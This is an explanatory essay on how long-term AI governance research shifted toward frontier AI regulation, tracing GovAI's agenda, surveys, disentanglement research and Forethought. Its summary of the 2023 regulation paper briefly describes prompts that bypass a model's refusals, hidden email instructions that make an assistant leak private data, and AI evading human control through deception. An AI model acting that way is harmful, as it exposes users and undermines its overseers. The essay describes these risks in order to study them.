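# Long-term AI governance ideas set aside during the turn to frontier AI regulation, and which of them returned

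## The research agenda of 2018 to 2020 and the regulatory agenda of 2023

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the study of them. A small research field took that name in the second half of the 2010s. Its members, many of them at the University of Oxford, asked how humanity should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than any that then existed, including who would share in the wealth and what institutions the world would need afterwards. By the end of 2023, the field's most prominent proposals had narrowed to safety rules for the few companies that build the most capable models. Several of the earlier ideas lost prominence during this shift, and some of them had returned by December 2026.

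A few terms recur in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is general. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and many of the field's early researchers and funders held it.

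### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is the fullest statement of the early programme. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics at Oxford, wrote its roughly fifty pages of questions and suggested reading to orient newcomers. He asked them to imagine that in a year's time a leading AI company sees a chance to reach superhuman ability in strategic fields such as hacking, persuasion or science, with 6 to 24 months of hard effort. Nobody in the scenario knows which abilities will come first or how to build the systems safely. Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for that moment and others like it. He separated it from AI safety, the technical work of making systems behave as their makers intend. Governance, in his account, concerns whether the people who build and use the systems have the incentives, time and training to act for everyone's benefit.

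His definitions were a little looser than those above. He counted AI as transformative if it could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, even if those changes fell short of an industrial revolution. By AGI he meant AI that can reason broadly across domains, which in principle might still reason less well than an adult. He cited a survey of AI researchers whose median answer gave about a 10 percent chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25 percent within two. He warned readers not to rely on those numbers, since the respondents had no track record as forecasters.

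Dafoe confined the agenda to extreme risks and named four: dictatorship made hard to overthrow by surveillance and autonomous weapons; war between great powers; superhuman AI systems whose goals diverge from human values; and a gradual loss of what people value, as competition forces them to trade it for power. Only the third requires the AI itself to go wrong, because the others could arise even if AI systems worked exactly as their owners wished.

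He sorted the research into three clusters and explained them by comparing the work to building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan.

One question in the technical landscape is how much safety costs. Dafoe treated the safety of a finished system as a function of inputs such as money, talent, computing power and testing time, and he set out the range of opinion about it. On the optimistic view, precautions cost perhaps 1 to 10 percent as much as developing the system. On a middling view they cost 10 to 100 percent as much, so a lot depends on whether companies have reason to pay. Pessimists think precautions cost more than the system itself, as they might for a moon landing with no earlier test flight. Existing institutions can probably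 cope if precautions are cheap and a slight lead over a rival brings little advantage, but the world may need much more radical arrangements if precautions are expensive and a slight lead brings a large advantage.

In the cluster on AI politics, Dafoe asked whether a race to build advanced AI grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. A developer who expects a large prize for finishing first has reason to skimp on caution. Dafoe also listed what an international body might do about such a race, from the weakest option to the strongest. It could set safety standards; verify compliance and authorise sanctions, somewhat as the World Trade Organization does; enforce compliance itself; or own the dangerous technology, like the atomic authority that American planners proposed after the Second World War.

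Ideal governance is the study of what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, such as arrangements that could keep dangerous new technology in check while infringing least on everyone's freedom. Dafoe called this research cluster the least developed, both in his document and in the field. He gave a practical reason to start early: people may find it easier to commit to sharing future wealth while nobody knows who will hold it. The Windfall Clause applies that reasoning by proposing that AI firms promise in advance to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits. Dafoe's later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, include the clause among the projects and add a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

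Dafoe did not rank the topics in the 2018 agenda. He thought a vast range of work was needed and advised newcomers to begin with whatever questions interested them. Only a small part of the agenda covers domestic regulation of AI companies, mostly as something to foresee. He wondered, for example, whether a public scare might lead to overly reactive rules.

### The people and the kinds of work

Dafoe's group began at Yale in 2016 and continued at Oxford from 2017. In 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The wider field was still small several years later. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Sam Clarke (2022) guessed that around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. They worked at GovAI and a handful of other research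 groups, at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Clarke placed long-term AI governance work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for high-level goals worth pursuing. It includes the question of when transformative AI will arrive, because slowly growing a large field of experts looks like a poor plan if the date is close. Tactics research takes a goal as given and looks for a way to reach it. Clarke's examples include the Windfall Clause and practices that would let outsiders check AI developers' claims about their own conduct.

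Later, policy development turns a plan into a precisely worded request to a government or company. Advocates work out who should make the request, to whom and when. Civil servants or company staff then carry it out. Clarke added that knowledge also flows back to researchers, who need to know what politicians might accept.

There was little agreement at the foundational end. Surveys had shown that researchers differed widely over how likely an AI catastrophe was and how one would come about. The field lacked what it calls strategic clarity, meaning knowledge of which intermediate goals would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. Clarke thought that without it, people working on policy should mostly build general capacity, and push for specific measures only where they were obviously good. Clarke's list of specific measures included a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command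 systems.

### The regulatory proposal of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared eighteen months after Clarke's overview and made a detailed case for regulating the developers of the most capable models. The 24 people who wrote it came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and several universities and think tanks, and being named on the paper did not commit them to every claim in it. There was some continuity with the older agenda. Dafoe had thanked four of the group in 2018 (Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Robert Trager), and the group thanked him in 2023.

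The group defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. (A foundation model is one that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.) Their examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They did not think any model then in use had these capabilities, but they included "could" in the definition because they wanted the rules to apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. Some of the 24 would have preferred to define the frontier by novelty and breadth of ability alone. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its AI summit that autumn, similarly included any general-purpose model that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day.

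"Frontier AI Regulation" begins its argument for special rules with what it calls the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, can appear abruptly. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Its argument does not depend on them, though, because users keep finding new abilities after release. Asking a system to reason step by step, or giving it a calculator and a search engine, can make it much more capable without changing the underlying model. Tests before release therefore cannot establish everything a model will be able to do.

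The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users write prompts that get around its refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may send out its owner's private data. The harm often depends on context that the developer never sees, since a model that can write an office memo can also write for a propaganda campaign.

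Another problem is proliferation. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost vastly less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could make it. Models spread through open release, imitation and theft. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on public websites. The next month a Stanford team spent under $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT using LLaMA, although the evidence suggests that this method falls short of the original. These problems compound one another, because a company may release a model without knowing it has a dangerous ability, fail to contain it, and be unable to recall it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular uses of AI, such as law enforcement, would leave some of the gravest risks unaddressed, and that regulators would also have to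 act during development.

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023) proposed three building blocks. First, experts, companies and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. Second, regulators would learn what developers are doing through mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Third, governments would ensure that companies comply. The enforcement options ranged from voluntary certification, which the paper treated as insufficient for frontier models, through an authority with power to impose fines, to licensing.

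Under licensing, a company would need permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug maker needs approval to sell a medicine. It might also need permission to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally long before the public does. The paper cites two precedents for control at that early stage, the special certificate that experimental aircraft need for test flights and the US register of people who handle dangerous pathogens. The group wanted licences only for the riskiest activities and thought licensing would be excessive for the AI systems of 2023.

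The standards would require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the risks found, and keep monitoring them after release. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology would need no extra restrictions. If tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months. An assistant that could help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, would be released only with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. A model that could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture would not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

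One option was to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The example was 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), perhaps more than any developer had used by then. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and anyone who can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces more capable models, so models below a fixed threshold grow more dangerous over time. The group suggested lowering the threshold by formula, but made no firm recommendation.

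They acknowledged several drawbacks. Rules cost money and slow innovation and, if written too early, may lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Companies might move to countries with laxer rules. Regulators who depend on industry for expertise may end up serving it, and a government could abuse its power over AI development. Licences could also concentrate power in the companies that hold them. The scheme also depends on capable models staying expensive to train. If millions of people could afford to make one, governments would do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences.

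Some of this was already in the 2018 agenda, where Dafoe listed whistleblower protection and an international safety agency among the matters to study. But the emphasis is very different. Dafoe treated the concentration of wealth and power as a research subject in its own right, whereas the 2023 proposal mentions it mainly as a possible side effect of licensing. The proposal gives international cooperation a short paragraph among the details to settle later. The group described frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies and said that it would leave many harms unaddressed.

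### Chronology, 2021 to 2023

GovAI left Oxford in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that Dafoe had been offered a senior post at DeepMind, that the university would not let him hold both positions, and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his. Replying to a reader's question under the announcement, a member of the group described most of its work up to then as fairly foundational, but said it had given policymakers more concrete advice in the previous one or two years.

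OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 July 2023, it posted *Frontier AI regulation* on its website. OpenAI employed several of the paper's 24 contributors.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, he directed the federal government to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure, and to act on competition, privacy, discrimination and job disruption. The order was withdrawn on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency.

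Days after Biden's order, in early November 2023, the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's discussion paper covered general-purpose models and left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

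## How far the agenda moved, judged from publications and surveys

Dafoe's agenda and the 2023 proposal are weak evidence on their own that anyone dropped the older themes, because researchers can keep working on a subject even when their field's best-known papers are about other topics. GovAI's annual reports list what its researchers published, which allows a broader comparison.

### GovAI's publications, 2020 to 2025

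In 2020, GovAI had nine core researchers and listed 17 reports and papers. These included the Windfall Clause, a paper on cooperative AI (research on giving AI systems the ability to cooperate and to help people cooperate), and a chapter on public policy and superintelligent AI by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. Its blog posts included an essay by Ben Garfinkel, "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?", on whether economic growth had sped up as the world economy got larger. The list also included a good deal of work that was not about the long-term future of AI, such as a study of women's suffrage and peace between states.

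By contrast, GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) highlights three works: a survey on safety practices, a study of the risks and benefits of open-sourcing powerful models, and "Frontier AI Regulation". GovAI had also put considerable effort into compute governance, the use of control over computing hardware to pursue policy goals.

The table below sorts the papers in five of the reports by subject. Each paper counts once, in the row that best fits its title and its summary, if GovAI gave one. The table excludes blog posts, opinion articles, formal advice to governments and the separate lists of work by outside affiliates. It has no column for 2022.

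| Main subject of the paper | 2020 | 2021 | Jan 2023 to Mar 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices, misuse and regulation | 2 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Older long-term themes | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other world politics | 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other economics and work | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
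| Everything else | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 24 | 37 | 29 | 28 |

The top three rows, which correspond roughly to the regulatory agenda, account for about one in eight papers in 2020 and 2021, 24 of 37 in the 2023 report, and about three-quarters in the two reports after that.

The older, long-term themes shrank later. They accounted for 3 of 17 papers at the start and a similar share, 6 of 37, in the 2023 report. By then, GovAI had mostly stopped publishing general political science, such as work on coercion and reputation between states, and miscellaneous papers on privacy, intellectual property and research ethics. The long-term themes then fell to 3 of 57 papers in 2024 and 2025 combined. Growth in the rest of GovAI's output cannot explain that fall, because the number of papers on these themes dropped as well as their share.

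This conclusion depends on which papers belong in the fourth row. For 2020, they are the papers on the Windfall Clause, cooperative AI and superintelligence. The five from GovAI's 2021 list are two on cooperative AI, a history of the American plan for international control of atomic energy, a guide to economic growth under transformative AI, and a review of new institutions for AI governance. The six from the 2023 report are two on the economics of a transition to AGI, two on international institutions, one on the cost of safety, and an essay called "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?". The only 2024 paper is about which parts of AI governance need international action. The two for 2025 are about sharing AI's benefits between countries and the risks when many advanced AI systems interact.

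Someone else could reasonably count the two papers on international institutions as part of the turn to regulation, which would cut the 2023 figure from six to four. The 2024 report also repeats seven papers from the 2023 report, one of them under a new title. Jonas Schuett's "AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function" became "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function". Without those seven, the top three rows hold 14 of the remaining 22 papers for 2024, about the same proportion as in the 2023 report.

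The count of titles has larger limits. It gives a short working paper the same weight as a year-long project, and it covers only GovAI, a small organisation whose profile could change if a few people left. Dafoe or his colleague Jeffrey Ding wrote or co-wrote all 11 of the papers on other world politics in the first two columns. Dafoe then went to DeepMind, and Ding later became a professor at George Washington University, so their subject may have faded only at GovAI.

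GovAI's descriptions of its work changed in the same direction as the counts. In the 2021 report Garfinkel, then acting director, wrote that the centre was building a global research community to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. Two years later, when GovAI was lending staff to the UK government, he defined the mission as helping key institutions make better decisions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) names compute governance, risk management and frontier regulation as its core research areas. It lists the economics of AI and international governance as "emerging" areas, although GovAI had published on both in 2021.

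### Surveys of the field

Two surveys were conducted, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after. In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance for the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and received 107 responses. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank, because the field lacked strategic clarity.

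Räuker and Aird asked each respondent for a "theory of victory", meaning a high-level plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get good outcomes that last. They also asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are narrower than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but broader than a particular project. In global health, a comparable goal would be developing cheaper malaria vaccines. Other questions asked how likely an existential catastrophe is and when transformative AI will arrive.

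The survey's existence shows that a major funder was still paying for work on foundational questions in late 2022. Less is publicly known about its results. Rethink Priorities first released its summary on request and later opened it to anyone with the link, but it still asks readers to follow a policy on sharing the contents. Aird gave one figure in *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Respondents put the chance of transformative AI by roughly 2042 at 50 percent. That figure suggests many of them expected to have time for slow research, but it does not show which goals they preferred.

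In a comment on the announcement, one of the survey's authors regretted that it had come before ChatGPT and other events that opened policy windows (short periods when governments are unusually open to proposals). The author added that readers might now notice odd omissions, but that the survey still worked as an overview for people who knew the basics. Aird's team had meanwhile taken up more applied work. In the interview, he described a database of policies the US government might adopt within five to ten years, a study of export controls, and a list of steps AI companies could be persuaded to take soon.

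Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser made a similar move. Around 2021 he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. In April 2023 he wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* that much had changed, and listed goals he tentatively favoured. His list and Rethink Priorities' new projects are some evidence that the shift went beyond GovAI, but these organisations shared funders and ideas, so they are not independent cases.

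GovAI ran the other survey in the spring of 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and received 51 responses. *New Survey*, a summary for GovAI's website, reports that 98 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat with each of five practices: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, restrictions on how customers use them, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

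None of the survey's 50 statements concerns sharing profits or governing the world after AGI, largely because the survey was about safety and governance practices inside companies. Still, a company could promise to share windfall profits, and Garfinkel co-authored both the 2020 paper on the Windfall Clause and the 2023 survey. The near-unanimous responses show what experts thought of the listed practices, but they cannot show that experts had stopped caring about the distribution of wealth, since none of the statements covered it.

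### What happened to each theme

The older questions stayed in the literature. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas published in November 2023, has three parts: work that clarifies the problems, work on who could act and by what means, and concrete proposals. The first part includes research that draws lessons from history, models and theory, much as Dafoe had recommended. Maas wanted the review to add to strategic clarity. But a review collects existing work, so it is weak evidence that people were still producing such work at the old rate. GovAI's lists, including the essays and talks that the table leaves out, are more informative about single themes.

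Work on sharing extreme profits paused and then returned in a different form. According to GovAI, the Windfall Clause inspired an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, whose later agenda concentrated on workers and jobs. GovAI listed nothing more on the clause until 2024, when Sam Manning and Saffron Huang published an opinion article with "Beyond the Windfall Clause" in its title. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists another article by Manning and Huang, on how to share AI's future wealth, and the paper on sharing benefits between countries.

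Research on the economics of AI continued through the regulatory turn, and GovAI strengthened it. In 2023 GovAI hired Manning as its first staff researcher on labour automation, a topic it expected to grow in importance. The same year Anton Korinek, an economist who worked with GovAI, gave evidence on jobs to a US Senate forum. The research questions also became more concrete. In 2021 Korinek and Philip Trammell had surveyed the "vast range of possibilities" for growth and wages under transformative AI. By 2025 Manning and others had estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17 percent of the tasks done by a US company's workforce, or 47 percent if companies partly integrated the models into their other software.

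International institutions became less prominent but stayed on the agenda. GovAI researchers contributed to two proposals in 2023 and advised on the AI summits that followed Bletchley Park. Those proposals concern managing AI during its development. The lists contain almost nothing, at any date, on how to govern a world that already has AGI, with Guive Assadi's "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?" the main exception. This fits Dafoe's remark in 2018 that ideal governance was the least developed part of the field.

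After 2020, GovAI's lists no longer include papers mainly about superintelligence or about the prospect of one actor dominating the world. Eoghan Stafford touched on the second subject in a 2023 submission to the US government, in which he proposed evaluating advanced models for their potential use by autocrats. His proposal turned Dafoe's concern about entrenched dictatorship into something a company could test before releasing a model.

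Research on races became scarcer, and it too moved closer to company practice. In 2023 Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager published a paper on how the price of computing power relates to the "safety tax", the extra cost of making AI safe. Two years later Sophie Williams and colleagues studied a clause in some companies' safety policies that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model. They found reasons for the same worry Dafoe had raised about races, but their evidence came from the companies' written policies.

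An essay and a webinar covered the possibility of explosive growth in 2020, but little in the lists for 2023 to 2025 addressed it directly. GovAI then named the automation of AI research as an area it wanted to enter in 2026. Cooperative AI left GovAI's core programme because the 2020 paper led to a foundation with $15 million to spend on the subject, so most later work on it would not appear in GovAI's reports.

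Efforts to clarify the field's basic questions shrank. In 2021 Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Schuett published a survey on how an AI catastrophe might come about, and Markus Anderljung and Carlier circulated a list of research ideas. Comparable work in the later lists has a narrower purpose. A 2024 catalogue of open problems by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues covered the technical tools that governance needs, but not what governance should ultimately achieve.

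## Disentanglement research, the attempt to clarify the questions first

The work on basic questions that shrank at GovAI had begun with a plan to identify the important questions about advanced AI first, and to recommend policies once researchers had some answers. Carrick Flynn explained the reasoning in September 2017, while recruiting staff for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and managing its AI strategy programme.

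### Flynn's argument

Flynn wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) for people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. He told those who wanted to work on AI policy that most of them could not yet contribute directly, however talented they were.

Flynn thought a good strategy for advanced AI depends on large questions, such as whether one actor or many will hold power, how to slow an arms race, and how openly researchers should publish. The terms in these questions are vague, the answers depend on one another, and no established discipline has suitable methods. He used the term disentanglement research for work that sorts out the basic concepts and questions of a field too unclear for ordinary research. He expected that a few people would first turn the vague questions into clear ones, then a larger number of specialists would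 study those, and policy recommendations would follow from their findings. Only then would there be work for the many people who could carry out policies.

Very few people could do the first step. Flynn had tried and failed, and he had watched people he considered much more capable struggle too. He said Nick Bostrom excelled at it, but he could not explain how. The only sign of talent he knew of was past success, which made recruiting hard.

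Flynn also thought that acting too early could do harm, and said his colleagues widely agreed. He did not know whether governments should loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents, even when they are not at fault. A wrong guess might be hard to undo, because people who have just lobbied for a law will struggle to get its opposite passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. Ordinary political instincts were little help, since he had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that antitrust law might make things worse and that invasive surveillance might make them better.

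Flynn made an exception for three recommendations: governments should fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that they also fund joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who read a draft, replied that a large new project might leak information and make AI a more political subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections. His reply tends to support Flynn's general point, since the two agreed on the goal but could not tell which measure would achieve it.

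Flynn advised most readers to build their skills and look for influential positions, especially in the US government, because a short period might come when the world suddenly needed many such people.

### What untangling a question means

Ben Garfinkel contributed an example to Flynn's post, asking which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to systems better than humans at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something in between was more likely. Writers such as Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had described AI development differently, but had trouble explaining to one another exactly where they disagreed, partly because terms like "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" were vague.

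Disentanglement research could usefully produce a clear list of scenarios. Researchers could then say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C, or that the world should try to steer towards A. Garfinkel did not apply this to a particular policy, but strict liability shows how it might work. If AI improves gradually, there will probably be many small accidents, and lawsuits over them will give developers a reason to take more care. If it improves in one jump, the first serious accident may be too large for any company to pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit will have much less effect. Two people who disagree about strict liability may therefore be disagreeing about the pace of AI progress, which forecasters can study.

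Jade Leung described more abstractly what such research should produce. One of her examples was dividing a possible future into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every case.

The idea spread among people interested in AI policy, but many of them found it hard to define. Lee Sharkey commented that disentanglement research seemed to need some disentangling itself. Another commenter searched FHI's website for the term, found nothing, and asked for three examples of good work. Someone suggested Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics. A 2019 forum thread, *How would you define "disentanglement research"?*, includes a clearer definition from Helen Toner, "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries".

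Flynn's post is now marked "No longer endorsed". He gives no reason there, and when a reader asked for an update three years later, nobody in the thread answered. By then he had been the founding assistant director of GovAI, and he also became a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. His page on CSET's website, *Carrick Flynn*, lists his subjects as AI policy and the law of national security and technology. He may have changed his mind about waiting, but he had also recommended policy careers to others.

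### Objections from Flynn's readers

One commenter doubted that anyone could work out AI strategy from first principles, because so much depends on how governments and companies behave. Drawing on experience of the medical establishment, the commenter argued that if ten clever outsiders drew up a tidy set of hypotheses about it, they would mostly produce nonsense that someone with years in the profession could refute in minutes. The commenter thought people should first work inside the relevant institutions, even on less important issues.

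This objection is a good one when the question is about an existing institution, but it is weaker for Garfinkel's question, since nobody has years of experience with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Flynn had also asked for people with experience of policy, defence and Chinese politics, so the disagreement was mostly about how much to rely on each kind of person.

Another commenter, who described having an inside view of Washington, argued that waiting has its own drawbacks. China had just released a national AI strategy, US think tanks were hiring, and politicians had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks on the strategic importance of AI. If careful people made no proposals, less careful people would, and would gain the influence that comes from being early. The commenter also argued that publishing a proposal lets others find its faults, and that mistakes made early, while they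 are still reversible, do less harm than the same mistakes made later.

Flynn's best reply is that an early mistake does little harm only if it can be reversed, and the commenter admitted that people may not know which actions are reversible. A policy window may also close long before researchers have finished clarifying the questions. Flynn's advice partly accounted for this, because people in influential positions can act when an opportunity comes. But they still need something to propose, and his plan did not explain what they should do if the research is unfinished.

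A third commenter asked whether the questions could ever be clarified. Foreseeing every flaw in a policy might be as hopeless as foreseeing every flaw in an AI design, the commenter suggested, so it could be better to start, watch what happens and adjust. But trial and error works only when people can recover from the errors. An arms race or a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again, and the commenter conceded that some policy mistakes might be impossible to correct. Partial clarity may also be enough to justify a measure, since even a rough list of scenarios could show that it helps in most of them.

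### Two assessments, 2021 and 2022

Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, and had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people. In July 2021 he reported that they agreed on very little. They disagreed about which intermediate goals would do more good than harm, and even about whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the field and brought more views.

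Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks. Few people shared the longtermist outlook and also had the right skills and interests. The field lacked strategic clarity, which made it hard to fund anyone else to pursue particular goals. And it was difficult to define research projects that would help choose among goals for researchers who did not think about the problem in longtermist terms. These bottlenecks reinforced one another, because the third meant Open Philanthropy could not simply pay outside experts to find the right goals, and there were too few insiders to do the work instead.

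Muehlhauser saw some value in the effort. The research he found most informative included forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, studies of the semiconductor supply chain, and Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Most of that is fairly conventional forecasting and industry analysis, so ordinary research may have contributed more than Flynn's sequence would suggest. Muehlhauser also advised most people who wanted to try strategy research to work in a government or a leading AI company first, much as Flynn's first critic had recommended.

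A reader who had helped governments with long-term planning disputed how hard the problem was. He had seen little use of common methods such as scenario planning and tabletop exercises, and researchers at several institutes had told him that nobody was doing this work. He also proposed a goal, making sure that the people in charge are well equipped to make good decisions when the time comes. Muehlhauser replied that there had been a fair amount of unpublished work, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already favour its conclusions. People did not agree on the reader's goal either, since some thought it harmful and others thought it would not matter enough. The exchange leaves open whether the questions were too hard or too few people had tried the right methods. Open Philanthropy later commissioned the Räuker and Aird survey.

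In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), Matthijs Maas tried to map the disagreement instead of resolving it. He listed 15 approaches, the last left blank for any view he had not thought of. The "partisan" approach, for instance, is to support one developer in the race, while the "coalitional" approach is to set up a joint programme to avoid a race. Others are to delay AGI or prevent it altogether. For each approach, Maas planned to set out its assumptions, what success would look like, historical parallels, and what to do in the near term.

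Maas distinguished strategic clarity from strategic consensus, which means that nearly everyone shares the same plan, and from strategic coherence, which requires only that different groups do not wreck one another's efforts. He suggested that a field with several well-reasoned plans might be better off than one with a single plan, provided the plans were coherent. This aim is much more modest than Flynn's, and a divided field could reach it.

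A reader who agreed with ten of the approaches objected that people should more or less pursue them all. Maas agreed that a mixture made sense under uncertainty, but pointed out that some of the actions conflict. For example, some people want to talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while others think it wiser to avoid the subject. The series stopped after its second instalment, although Maas told a reader that he intended to finish it as a long report.

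### The end of FHI and the return of macrostrategy

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Flynn had hoped to gather a group of strategy researchers, closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI wrote that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher there, blamed "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in a report quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. In a statement that appears in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision difficult and praised the institute's work. These accounts describe a dispute between the institute and its university, and give no reason to think that FHI closed because interest in its questions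 had declined. The freeze also began well before ChatGPT was released.

Similar work continued elsewhere under the name macrostrategy. FHI had also used the term, and Flynn's post advertised two jobs in "AI macrostrategy". *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies it to finding neglected issues, ranking priorities, and considering what kind of future to aim for. The guide names Forethought as the clearest example of an organisation doing this for AI.

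Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024. Sidhu-Brar (2025) announced it in *Forethought* the following March, naming FHI and a former Open Philanthropy research team as inspirations. The group planned to stay small, give its senior researchers broad freedom, and consider ideas too strange for mainstream politics. It would write mainly for specialists in companies, think tanks and government rather than lobby policymakers. Two wealthy donors had funded about another year of work. According to Forethought's *Donate*, the group published more than 20 papers in its first year, including some on AI-assisted coups. It was still hiring in the summer of 2026.

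Forethought differs from Flynn's plan partly because it starts from a particular expectation about the future, whereas Garfinkel wanted to compare scenarios. Its founders thought the most likely time for AI to take over most AI research was within two to eight years, and much of their work is about what would follow. Starting from one expectation makes the questions easier to handle, and *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a forum essay, similarly argues that growing evidence for short timelines has made the whole subject more tractable. But the results will be less useful if progress turns out to be slow.

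The group also proposes action without waiting for agreement. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which Forethought published in March 2026, lists organisations that people could set up immediately, such as one that tests whether AI models behave as their developers promise. Forethought's staff disagreed somewhat about which projects belonged at the top. One project aims to automate macrostrategy by collecting examples of good strategic reasoning to train and test AI systems. The group expects this to be difficult, because correct answers are hard to establish and few people reason well enough about such matters to provide examples or judge the results. Flynn had run into the same shortage when he tried to hire. 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on automating the work soon.

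### Whether the questions were answered

Flynn had claimed that most policy work had to wait, but governments began to act in 2023, and Muehlhauser himself published a list of policies he tentatively favoured. Nobody can yet tell whether the measures of 2023 made a good outcome more likely, so the earlier caution may still have been right. Flynn's advice to get into position looks better, because people at GovAI and elsewhere were able to help when governments wanted it.

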